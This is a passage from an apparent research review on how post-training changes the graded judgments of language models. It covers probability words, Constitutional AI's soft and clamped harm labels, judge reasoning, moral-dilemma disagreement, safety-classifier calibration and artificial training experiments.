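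The models gave both "unlikely" and "likely" higher numbers than people do. People's averages for the two words add up to 85, and the models' averages add up to about 96. This looks more like a shift than sharpening, because exaggerating the difference between the words would have lowered the number for "unlikely". The numbers for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" may have risen about 2 points more on average than those for "likely" and "probable", which would bring the opposites a little closer together. That difference was only borderline significant, and it was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. The human norms are more than 30 years old, so some of the shift could reflect changes in how people use the words.

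The models' answers differed most from the human norms on "possible", averaging about 51 compared with 37 for people. However, people split into two groups, one answering near 0 and the other near 50, so their average describes neither group well. The models' average is close to the second group's answer. When they had to explain their answers, several of the GPT-5 models gave much more varied numbers for "possible". Petridis and colleagues suggest that writing an explanation led the models to use more than one reading of the word. If so, these models still had the other reading, even though their short answers rarely expressed it.

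The study also measured how much detail is lost when a model turns a number into a word and back again. GPT-5.4 returned only nine different numbers from 26 starting ones but missed the starting number by just 5.0 points on average, so a model can merge neighbouring values without losing much of the scale. Always answering 50 would miss by 25 points on average, and four of the smaller models did worse than that.

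Petridis and colleagues think the models learned the order of these words from pretraining text, without needing alignment. That is plausible, but the study does not compare any base model with its tuned version, so it can't test the idea or show whether post-training caused the upward shift.

### From "slightly" to a number

In Tabach (2026), *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 merged words more severely. It received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set the share of time as a number. Tabach tested ten intensity words, 30 times each, without telling the model the current share. At a temperature of 0, the ten words produced only five different medians.

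| Intensity words | Median share of time |
|---|---|
| "Moderately" | 0.45 |
| "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat", "mildly" | 0.50 |
| "Considerably", "substantially", "significantly" | between 0.60 and 0.70 |
| "Drastically", "dramatically" | 0.70 |

The model answered exactly 0.50 for the four weakest words in every run. For yes-probabilities, this would be called collapse. Raising the temperature to 0.7 only increased the number of distinct medians to six. But "slightly more" has no definite size when the starting point is unknown, and Tabach did not test an instruction with no intensity word. The model might answer 0.50 to any request for an increase that isn't clearly large.

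Giving the model a starting point changed the results considerably. When the current share was 0% or 5%, strong words produced shares about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones. At 75%, all ten words gave 80%. At 89%, the model still made small increases for the weak words but no change in any of the 30 runs for "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly". "Drastically" usually produced an increase to about 91%, perhaps because the model took it to mean "as much as possible". How much the model distinguishes between these words therefore depends heavily on the room left for an increase.

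Tabach did not give people the same task, so we don't know whether they would also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" alike. He says RLHF may explain the repeated 0.50, because raters may reward moderate answers, but 50% may also be a common default in training text. Testing a base model and its tuned version on these instructions would help distinguish these explanations, since a default learned from text should already be present in the base model.

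## Harm comparisons in Constitutional AI: soft labels and near-certain ones

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes two ways of using one language model's judgments of harm as training labels for another. In the first, a base model picked the less harmful of two answers straight away, and its probabilities served as soft labels. In the second, an RLHF model wrote out its reasoning before picking, and its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. This comparison doesn't show whether RLHF made the judgments near-certain, because the second version also added reasoning. Later work shows that reasoning narrows the spread of a model's verdicts even when the model stays the same.

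### From two answers to a soft label

The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They took an assistant already tuned on self-corrected answers and had it write two answers to a prompt, which was typically designed to elicit something harmful. They then gave a feedback model the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle consists of a question about which answer is less harmful and an instruction to choose the one that a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give. The feedback model's prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers measured the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" as the continuation.

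Dividing each probability by their total gives the soft label, as with the yes-probability. The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness. That model then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

These labels compare two answers and don't indicate whether either one is harmful. Two detailed guides to burglary could get a label of 0.5, and so could two polite refusals. A label of 0.9 means the model strongly favours one answer as less harmful, though both might be harmless. The labels can therefore show whether a model separates close comparisons from clear ones, but not where "harmful" stops applying.

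### How well the soft labels worked

Bai and colleagues report that, for the version without reasoning, soft labels led to "much better results" than hard labels. Hard labels give the favoured answer 1 and the other 0, so, like majority labels, they discard how strong the preference was. The researchers suspect that the soft labels did better because they were fairly well calibrated, but they give no figure for the improvement.

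*Constitutional AI* also describes the calibration of its 52-billion-parameter model's labels as reasonable, and plots it without a summary number. The plot uses comparisons that the researchers wrote and ranked themselves, so a label of 0.7 is well calibrated if they ranked the favoured answer higher about 70% of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) sets a different target, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the answer. If a model gives 0.95 to a set of answers and the researchers ranked 95% of them higher, it is well calibrated against their rankings, even if ordinary people split 60 to 40 on every pair. Good calibration on these questions is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the base model's labels matched how much people disagree about harm.

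### Near-certain labels and clamping

For the version with reasoning, the researchers replaced the base model with an RLHF model because it typically wrote better reasoning. They had trained this model only on human judgments of helpfulness, not harm. They rewrote the question as a conversation, asked the model to think step by step, and showed it several hand-written examples of such reasoning. The model's reasoning typically stated which answer was preferable, so the probabilities measured after it were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated.

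When the researchers trained on these labels directly, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. They therefore clamped the labels, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. Again judging qualitatively, they found that a range of 20–80% improved the results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so they used 40–60% for their main results.

The table shows what clamping does to four possible labels. The reward gap is the difference in score that a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model would learn from each label.

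| Original label | Clamped to 20–80% | Clamped to 40–60% | Reward gap, original | Reward gap, 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4.60 | 0.41 |

Clamping makes the labels less extreme but not more graded, since labels of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99 all become 0.60. Most labels were near 0 or 1 after reasoning, so most clamped labels must have been exactly 0.4 or 0.6.

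Training on soft labels can still produce an assistant with strong preferences. As in the tomato example, a 60% preference can end at 0.98 after reinforcement learning. Clamping presumably helped because a reward gap of 4.6 would have pushed the model more than ten times as hard as a gap of 0.41.

The labelling method made only a small difference to the finished assistants. In crowdworkers' comparisons, the assistant trained with reasoning and clamping seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on the base model's soft labels.

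### Why an argument makes the verdict near-certain

A language model computes the probability of each token from all the text before it, including text it has just written. Suppose answer (A) explains how locks work to somebody who may be a burglar, while answer (B) refuses and insults the user. A model that reasons before choosing might focus on the possible burglary and conclude that (B) is less harmful, or focus on the insult and conclude that (A) is. Once it has written "so (A) is less harmful", almost any verdict other than "(A)" would contradict that sentence. A probability of 0.98 for "(A)" is then a poor estimate of how close the comparison was, because it measures how likely the text is to continue with "(A)" after that conclusion.

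*CALIBER* (2026) makes a similar distinction for questions with correct answers. Confidence before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, whereas confidence afterwards estimates how likely the answer it reached is to be correct. For a disputed harm comparison, the first is closer to what a soft label should record.

The gradation can survive in the choice of argument. If r stands for one piece of reasoning that the model might write, the overall probability of the verdict (A) is

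P(A) = Σ P(r)·P(A | r)

where the sum runs over all possible pieces of reasoning. Say that 60% of the model's arguments favour (A) and lead to a probability of 0.98 for it, while the other 40% favour (B) and leave (A) with 0.02. The average is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.60. For a second comparison, in which 90% of the arguments favour (A), the average is 0.88. A single argument would usually give 0.98 in both cases, so only the averages separate the close comparison from the clearer one.

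### Averaging over many arguments

Estimating that average takes a fair number of sampled arguments. In the 60% example, the standard error is 0.47 with one argument, 0.21 with five, 0.09 with 25 and 0.05 with 100. Five arguments would often be too few to distinguish the two comparisons above, but 25 would usually be enough.

Bai and colleagues write that they could not extract soft labels after reasoning without sampling several arguments per label. In a separate test of how well models pick the better of two answers, they averaged the probabilities from five arguments and got a small further improvement. They did not do this for the training labels, where five arguments per comparison would have meant generating more than 900,000 arguments.

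The preference model may have averaged the clamped labels to some extent. If 60% of arguments favour the milder answer in many similar comparisons, about 60% of the clamped labels will be 0.6 and the rest 0.4, for an average of 0.52. If 90% favour it, the average is 0.58. A preference model that generalises across similar comparisons could learn this difference, although clamping compresses the whole scale to between 0.4 and 0.6.

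Averaging helps only if the model's reasoning leads to different verdicts on different runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three tuned models three times each on identical prompts. When the task was to choose between two chatbot conversations or call a tie, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. If there were only two possible verdicts, three runs would agree about that often if each run had an 85% chance of giving one verdict and a 15% chance of giving the other. Some of the variation may come from sampling the verdict itself and not the reasoning before it.

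In the same study, the majority verdict of three runs was more accurate than a single run when the models checked summaries for factual errors. Accuracy rose from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3-32B and from 69.8% to 72.3% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Turning off random sampling made both models slightly less accurate than a typical sampled run. The gains from majority voting are in accuracy, however, and a majority verdict is still all-or-nothing, so getting a soft label requires keeping the proportion of runs that gave each verdict.

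Even a precise average describes only the arguments this model tends to write. If an aligned model nearly always writes that the refusal is less harmful, the average will be close to 1 even if people are evenly divided.

### Reasoning added while the model stays the same

Bai and colleagues tested a base model without reasoning and an RLHF model with it. Separating the effects of RLHF and reasoning would require testing both models with and without reasoning. Their paper compares base and RLHF models on accuracy, but not on how widely each model's verdicts spread.

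Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) make half of the missing comparison in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had four tuned models judge other models' answers, with and without writing a short explanation first, and used the full distribution of verdict probabilities instead of only the most probable verdict. For GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they also report the standard deviation of that distribution, which for a choice between two answers is 0 when the verdict is certain and 0.5 when it is evenly split. Writing the explanation first reduced the average standard deviation in all 12 combinations of model, test and question format.

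The next table shows results on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, using the format closest to Constitutional AI's, a straight choice between two answers. Accuracy uses only the pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. The squared error uses all 1,814 pairs and compares the model's probability with the average human vote, so it is lower when the model's probabilities reflect how divided the raters were.

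| Judge | Spread with reasoning | Spread without | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Squared error with reasoning | Squared error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.012 | 0.114 | 87.3% | 85.9% | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.186 | 0.331 | 80.0% | 76.5% | 0.126 | 0.135 |

Reasoning cut GPT-4o's spread by about 90% and Llama's by a little under half. It made GPT-4o slightly more accurate where people agreed but moved its probabilities further from the human votes overall. The smaller Llama model depended more on the reasoning and improved on both measures with it. The human votes measure disagreement only roughly, because each pair received fewer than two votes on average.

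The same division appears on safety questions. In the safety section of RewardBench, another test, GPT-4o chose the better answer 88.5% of the time with reasoning and 90.8% without it. The three smaller models lost between 5 and 19 points when they had to answer immediately. A developer who removes the reasoning to keep the labels graded may therefore get more wrong labels, particularly with a weak feedback model.

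The lost gradation also shows up when the order of the two answers is swapped. On RewardBench, the swap changed GPT-4o's probability by about 0.09 on average, with or without reasoning. But the average squared change was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. Each change is between 0 and 1, so an average square this close to the plain average means that, with reasoning, nearly all the change came from complete reversals, on roughly one pair in twelve. Without reasoning, the changes were more often partial.

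A wider spread is useful only on pairs that people disagree about. Wang and colleagues tested this on pairs with several human votes, adding a tie as a third option. GPT-4o's spread correlated weakly with the spread of the human votes, at 0.19 with reasoning and 0.27 without. Llama's spread showed no significant correlation either way. Removing the reasoning restored some uncertainty, but much of it was on pairs that people largely agreed about.

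These results show that written reasoning can produce near-certain verdicts without any change of model. Wang and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show how much the switch to an RLHF model contributed in Constitutional AI. GPT-4o's average spread without reasoning was already small, at 0.114, which means that at most 23% of its verdicts could have been evenly split. It is unknown whether its base version would have been less certain. The insurance study changed only the model and read answers at the first token. It found a wider range of probabilities after tuning in all six pairs, so the switch may also have contributed to the near-certain verdicts in Constitutional AI.

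Wang and colleagues also used only one explanation per question, generated by always taking the most probable next token. They measured certainty after that single explanation and did not test whether averaging over many would restore the spread.

Reasoning can sometimes help models represent disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared 60 set-ups across three tasks in which models had to capture how human annotators differ. Asking RLHF models to reason first improved their performance, but the kind of reasoning that models learn from reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers made it worse. Reasoning may help on these tasks because a model considering how people might disagree can settle on an intermediate number, whereas a model deciding which answer is better has to choose one.

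### Stated probabilities and fitted scores

Asking the feedback model for a percentage takes less computation than sampling dozens of arguments. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. Token probabilities above 0.8 averaged 0.98, but the answers given those probabilities won only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities above 0.8 averaged 0.88, and those answers won 76% of the time. Across five probability bands, the average error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Stated probabilities were still unreliable in the middle of the range, where answers rated between 0.6 and 0.8 won less often than those rated between 0.4 and 0.6.

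Another approach has the model score each answer, then fits a factor that converts score differences into the probability that people prefer one answer over the other. The same kind of rescaling undoes sharpening. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), this approach worked well for seven of eight models, with an average calibration error of at most 0.06. The eighth, Qwen3.5-27B, was overconfident by about 10 percentage points throughout. However, fitting the factor requires some human votes, which Constitutional AI tried to avoid using for harm.

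## "Unsafe", "harmful" and "wrong": verdicts of aligned models and safety classifiers

The soft labels in Constitutional AI compare two answers, but a moderator usually has to decide whether a single message is harmful. Researchers have compared people's verdicts on single cases with those of aligned models and safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe. None of the main comparisons includes a base model, so they can show whether tuned models give more extreme verdicts than people do, but not whether post-training caused the difference.

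### How much people disagree

For a study of safety classifiers in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) had two people judge whether 200 chatbot responses were harmful. Both followed the same written guidelines, but their agreement was only 0.21 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers chose the responses based on the verdicts of two automated judges, so the sample is not typical of chatbot output. Kappa also tends to be low when one label is rare. The disagreement is clearest for responses that one automated judge confidently passed and the other flagged. A third of these were called harmful by at least one person, but none were called harmful by both.

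Two people per response are too few to estimate an application rate, but larger samples exist for questions about moral acceptability. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The final set has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, or about 32 per dilemma.

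At least 90% of commenters agreed on each of 323 dilemmas, one fifth of the set. However, the researchers report five bands of agreement, from an even split to near-unanimity, each with 323 or 324 dilemmas. This even spread probably reflects how they assembled the set, so one fifth is not an estimate of how often people agree about everyday conduct. Commenters can also read earlier replies, which may make them more likely to agree.

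Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas from a collection written to be ambiguous. In each dilemma, one of two possible actions breaks a moral rule. Between 30% and 70% of people chose that action in 12 of the dilemmas. In the other eight, at least 70% made the same choice.

Human application rates can therefore be fairly extreme even for dilemmas that are meant to be hard. A model that nearly always gives the same verdict on a dilemma is exaggerating if people are evenly split on it, but not if nearly all of them give that verdict too.

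### Dilemmas that split people evenly

Russo and colleagues asked ten released models whether the behaviour in each dilemma was acceptable, repeating the question as many times as there were human judgments. Their main measure is the gap between the share of people who answered "acceptable" and the share of the model's answers that were "acceptable". The average gap was 0.25 for GPT models and 0.22 for a panel that mixed the answers of several models.

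These averages are hard to interpret because two opposite kinds of model would also score about 0.25. Suppose the dilemmas are spread evenly over the five bands. A model that always gave the majority verdict would have a gap of 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% do, while a model that gave each verdict half the time would have gaps of 0.45 and 0.05 in those bands. Both would average 0.25 over the whole set.

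The gap within each band does distinguish between them. The actual models matched people well where agreement was at least 90% and did worst where people were almost evenly split, with a gap of about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.3 for the panel. This pattern resembles that of the model that always gives the majority verdict, but is less extreme. If people are split 50–50, a gap of 0.34 means the model gives the same verdict about 84% of the time. Russo and colleagues report that on the most ambiguous dilemmas even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

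Some of the increase in the gap is due to chance. Two sets of 32 answers from the same evenly split population would differ by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.04 if 95% of the population agreed. The models also read dilemmas rewritten by GPT-4o-mini, while people had judged the original posts. A detail lost in rewriting could make a model's verdict differ from people's for reasons unrelated to how graded its judgments are.

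The models' answers contained some useful variety. Setting the temperature to 0, which nearly always produces a model's most probable answer, raised GPT-4o-mini's gap from 0.25 to 0.34 and the panel's from 0.22 to 0.29. The panel probably did better than single models for the same reason that averaging over several arguments helps, since models that are each nearly certain can still disagree.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Ten values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. Prompting models with values sampled from people's explanations, with no further training, reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. The 0.05 figure is surprisingly low unless these dilemmas had more judgments than average, because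 32 random answers would typically miss an even split by about 0.07.

### Middling judgments on the wrong dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 instruction-tuned models, most of which also had preference training. In one dilemma, the model must decide whether to kill the leader of a gang when this is the only way to save its hostages. Each model answered every dilemma 60 times, in three question formats and with the two actions in both orders. "Boundary mass" is the researchers' measure of how often the share of rule-breaking answers fell between 0.3 and 0.7. A high value means many middling judgments.

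The table compares selected models with people on the 20 surveyed dilemmas. For the agreement column, the researchers sorted each share into one of three classes (below 0.4, 0.4 to 0.6, or above 0.6) and checked whether the model and people fell into the same one. Cross-entropy is the logarithmic loss used in supervised training, with people's shares as soft labels, so lower is better.

| Respondent | Dilemmas with a share of 0.3 to 0.7 | Agreement with people | Cross-entropy |
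|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.5 to 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.5 to 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at most 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | at most 0.2 | 0.65 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | at most 0.2 | 0.45 | 3.44 |

Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct gave about as many middling judgments as people did, but often on different dilemmas. Their agreement with people was about the same as picking one of the three classes at random. GPT-4o-mini had the highest agreement of all 22 models, but it was much too certain, so its cross-entropy was nearly four times that of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

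None of the 22 models did well on cross-entropy. The best scored 0.74, which is worse than the 0.69 (assuming natural logarithms) that a model would get by splitting its answers evenly on every dilemma. The scores above 2 are harder to compare with each other, because a model's loss would be infinite if it never chose an action that some people chose, so the researchers must have capped or adjusted such cases.

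Some of the middling values may also be artifacts of the method. A model that always picks the first option scores exactly 0.5 when its answers are averaged over both orders. Sauter and Schirmer also entered 0.5 for any question format in which a model gave no valid answer, perhaps because it refused. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused or gave invalid answers far more often than the other models, so part of its apparent indecision may be refusal. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the indecision of the two older models to random noise.

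They also suggest that preference training made newer models more decisive, because it penalises noncommittal replies. Preference training could well have this effect, but their comparison can't test the idea because the older and newer models also differ in size, training text and developer.

Three of the models, OpenHermes-2.5, Zephyr-7B-Beta and Mistral-7B-Instruct, share a base model, Mistral-7B. OpenHermes and Zephyr gave fewer judgments close to 0.5 than Mistral-7B-Instruct did. Zephyr had preference training, but the other two had only instruction tuning, so post-training can change how decisive a model is even without preference training. Mistral-7B itself wasn't tested, so we don't know whether any of the three was more decisive than the base model.

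Decisive models can still respond strongly to context. Sauter and Schirmer added details to each dilemma, such as the good that breaking the rule would do or a family tie to the victim. People became 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action, depending on the kind of detail. Most models also shifted by 5 to 15 points on average. But in a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people shifted moderately, while some models went from never choosing the rule-breaking action to always choosing it. A steep response curve would have this effect, since a small change in the considerations near the boundary would reverse the verdict.

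### Yes-or-no answers and graded ratings

A model's answer to a moral question also depends on how the options are labelled. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, a news release from the Royal Society, describes a study in which labelling the options "Case 1" instead of "(A)" influenced answers. Such effects matter most for borderline cases, where a small influence can change the verdict.

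Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several of these effects in ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, none of them a base model. The study is separate from the earlier one by Huang, Lu and Cai, and covers twenty moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?", it gives a favourable verdict, uses the word "yes" and may be choosing the option printed first. Huang therefore asked about both approval and opposition, reversed the printed order, and replaced "yes" and "no" with other labels.

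The largest biases came almost entirely from the answer's word and position. Several of the newest models had a separate bias, of up to 0.42, toward an answer because of its role as a verdict. This bias appeared only when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. When he only swapped "approve" with "oppose", these models seemed almost unbiased. In GPT-5.6-Luna, more reasoning reduced the verdict bias from 0.42 to 0.22 but barely changed the bias that the swap detected.

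Huang also asked for graded ratings that involved no yes-or-no choice. These varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms of the question, compared with up to 0.9 for yes-or-no answers. The ratings were then used to estimate θ, the model's stance on a dilemma, where 0 means that it leans neither way. The relation between stance and verdict has roughly this form:

P(favourable verdict) = σ((θ ± m)/s)

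Here m is the shift caused by the question's form, and its sign depends on that form. The parameter s measures how far a stance must be from 0 before the verdict becomes nearly certain, so 1/s acts as a slope.

Suppose m and s are both 0.1. For a dilemma with a stance of 0.05, the two forms of the question give probabilities of 0.82 and 0.38, which are opposite verdicts. For a stance of 0.8, both probabilities are above 0.99. The push is the same in both cases, but it noticeably changes the probability only near the boundary. Huang found this pattern in the models' actual answers.

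Across models and reasoning settings, s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. If the question did not push the model toward either answer, a stance of 0.1 would become a probability of about 0.53 at s = 0.95 and 0.97 at s = 0.03. The sampling temperature was 1 throughout, so it does not explain these differences. In a separate check on an open model, reasoning before the answer halved s, which doubles the slope. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that reasoning can make a model's verdicts more certain without changing the model.

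A decisive model can also seem more robust than it is. Gemini 3 Flash showed little overall bias, but only three dilemmas were close enough to its boundary to reveal any. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning also showed little bias, and its result is much more convincing because 17 of the 18 dilemmas in its analysis were near the boundary.

Huang's s compares a model's verdicts with its own ratings, not with people's application rates. A low s means the ratings preserve distinctions that the verdicts largely hide. It doesn't mean that the ratings rank the dilemmas as people would, or that the verdicts are more extreme than people's.

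Huang also removed the answer options and let the models state in their own words what they would do. Two other models classified the replies, and both classified 97.5% of them as committing to one course of action. The share of replies favouring each course still followed the ratings closely across dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87. Asking what a model would do may encourage a definite answer, so these results don't show that the models would deny that a dilemma is borderline.

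### What a classifier's probability means

Safety classifiers usually apply a fixed criterion, such as whether a response helps someone cause harm, and many can give a probability as well as a label. Lee and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns only probabilities, alongside the open classifiers Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard. They used WildGuardTest, a set of responses that people had labelled harmful or not.

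Against those labels, the average calibration error was 0.014 for Jev, 0.049 for Llama-Guard-3 and 0.056 for WildGuard, so even WildGuard's probabilities were off by less than 6 percentage points on average.

Jev nevertheless passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses with at least 93% confidence that they were harmless. It never flagged a harmless response with that much confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can make such misses. If it gives 600 responses a 5% probability of harm, about 30 of them will be harmful.

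However, the misses don't look random. When Lee and colleagues set the other classifiers to be confident equally often, Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 15 of the same 30 responses and WildGuard 16. If the classifiers' errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have shared only about three. They suggest that the shared errors lie on a boundary that people also find unclear. Their evidence is the 200 responses that the two people judged, which were not part of WildGuardTest, so the explanation is plausible but not established for these 30.

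If some of the 30 are borderline, a single "harmful" label may describe them badly. In a hypothetical comparison, two classifiers assess four equally large groups of messages. One predicts the majority's label perfectly, and the other outputs the application rate.

| People who say "harmful" | Majority label | Predicts the label | Reports the application rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Harmful | 1.00 | 0.98 |
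| 60% | Harmful | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 40% | Not harmful | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 2% | Not harmful | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Measured against majority labels, the first classifier has a calibration error of 0 and the second has an error of 0.21, because the second gives 0.60 to a group in which every label is "harmful". If each label came instead from one randomly chosen person, the two errors would be reversed.

Jev's figure of 0.014 therefore shows that its probabilities forecast the WildGuardTest labels well, but not that they match application rates. Testing for that match would require many judgments of each response.

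### A middle label

A classifier can also have a separate label for borderline cases, so that they don't have to be marked either safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard, which Lee and colleagues used to check other models' responses, has the labels "Safe", "Controversial" and "Unsafe". A service for children could block everything marked "Controversial", while a forum for adults could allow it or send it to a moderator. For their main measure, Lee and colleagues counted "Controversial" as safe so that the results would cover only clear harm.

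A middle label still leaves the cases within it unranked. If 35% of people would call one message unsafe and 65% would say so of another, both might be labeled "Controversial". The probabilities of the three labels could recover some of this order, but only if researchers keep all three. Suppose a classifier gives 0.10 to "Safe", 0.70 to "Controversial" and 0.20 to "Unsafe". Comparing only "Unsafe" with "Safe" gives 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67, which makes the message look probably unsafe even though "Controversial" has the highest probability. The yes-probability has the same problem when a model is more likely to answer "it depends" than "yes" or "no".

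The training examples determine whether the label marks messages that divide people. A classifier trained on examples that divided human raters would learn something close to an application rate. If the examples were instead ones on which other classifiers disagreed, it would learn where classifiers are uncertain, and people may not be divided over the same messages.

The human judgments collected by Lee and colleagues provide only a weak check. Among responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard marked "Controversial" or "Unsafe", the final human label was "harmful" for 13.3%. For the "Unsafe" ones alone, the figure was 11.1%. People therefore labeled the "Unsafe" responses harmful no more often than the "Controversial" ones. But there were only 18 "Unsafe" responses, and all were cases on which Jev and Qwen3Guard disagreed.

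### Probabilities and thresholds as rewards

Developers can also use a classifier's verdicts to train another model, either as probabilities or as yes-or-no labels. Lee and colleagues tried both with Jev. In one version, the reward for answering a harmful prompt was 1 minus the probability of harm. In the other, the reward was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

With the threshold, reducing the probability of harm from 0.51 to 0.49 earns the full reward, and reducing it further to 0.01 earns nothing more. The reward therefore doesn't push the model from a borderline answer to a clearly harmless one. Most groups of sampled answers also received identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from them.

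When the reward was the probability itself, answers that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard judged harmful became less common in all 11 runs, though the decrease was statistically significant in only seven. They became more common in both runs that used the threshold. The researchers tested the threshold only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and most of their measurements relied on other automated judges. They also started from models that already had post-training, and measured how harmful the models' answers were, not how the models apply the word "harmful".

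## Controlled training runs: is the gradation erased or only unused?

A tuned model that answers only 0.01 or 0.99 may have lost the base model's finer distinctions, or it may still contain them but not use them in its answers. Developers may be able to recover an unused distinction by reading the model another way, but they would have to teach an erased one again. Researchers can rarely tell which has happened in a released model, because nobody knows exactly what distinctions the base model drew. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, avoided this problem by training small models on artificial data, for which they could calculate the information a perfect predictor would have.

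### A reward that reads only the class

Each artificial world produces a stream of tokens from a hidden state that changes from time to time. In the main world, the state has two independent parts, which we call the class and the detail. There are three classes with two tokens each, and the detail affects which of the two appears. If the first class has the tokens A and B, a stretch with many As and Bs suggests that this class is active, and a surplus of As is a clue to the detail. The tokens are noisy evidence, so a model has to infer both parts from everything it has read so far.

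The researchers first trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. These networks served as base models and became almost as accurate as the data allow, which requires keeping track of both the class and the detail. In post-training, the network had to name a token whenever it reached a special marker. It earned a reward of 1 if the token belonged to the active class and 0 otherwise, so A and B always earned the same reward, whatever the detail. The base model, however, preferred A or B depending on what it had inferred about the detail.

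Li and colleagues then asked three questions about the ignored detail:

- Is it still represented? They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to recover the model's information about the detail from its internal activations.
- Does the decision use it? They compared pairs of streams with the same evidence about the class but different evidence about the detail, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed.
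- How much space does it take up? They measured the share of the variance in the activations that it accounts for.

They call a distinction erased if the probe can no longer recover it, and rerouted if the probe can recover it but the decision no longer depends on it. They call it rescaled if the decision still uses it but it accounts for less variance.

Li and colleagues divide the information about the detail into a visible component, which affects the next token, and an invisible component, which matters only for later tokens. The table gives results for the main world as ratios to the model before post-training, so every comparison is matched. The last two columns cover both components together.

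| Post-training | Visible part decodable | Invisible part decodable | Used by the decision | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Supervised tuning, equal reward | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Reinforcement learning or DPO, β = 0.04 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
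| Supervised tuning, heavy weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.04, heavy weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

### Unused after supervised tuning

Supervised tuning and anchored reinforcement learning (β = 1) reached almost the same reward, 0.693 and 0.691, so they had learned the task about equally well. The visible part of the detail remained almost fully decodable after both. But supervised tuning cut that part's effect on the decision to 0.15 of its original size, while anchored reinforcement learning left it at 1.00.

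The results differ because the choice between A and B was determined differently in the two kinds of training. In supervised tuning, a demonstrator who knew the class chose without regard to the detail, and the network learned to do the same, as expected from training that reproduces its labels. In anchored reinforcement learning, the reward did not determine the choice, and the anchor kept it close to the starting model's. If the demonstrator had chosen according to the detail, supervised tuning would have taught the network to keep using it.

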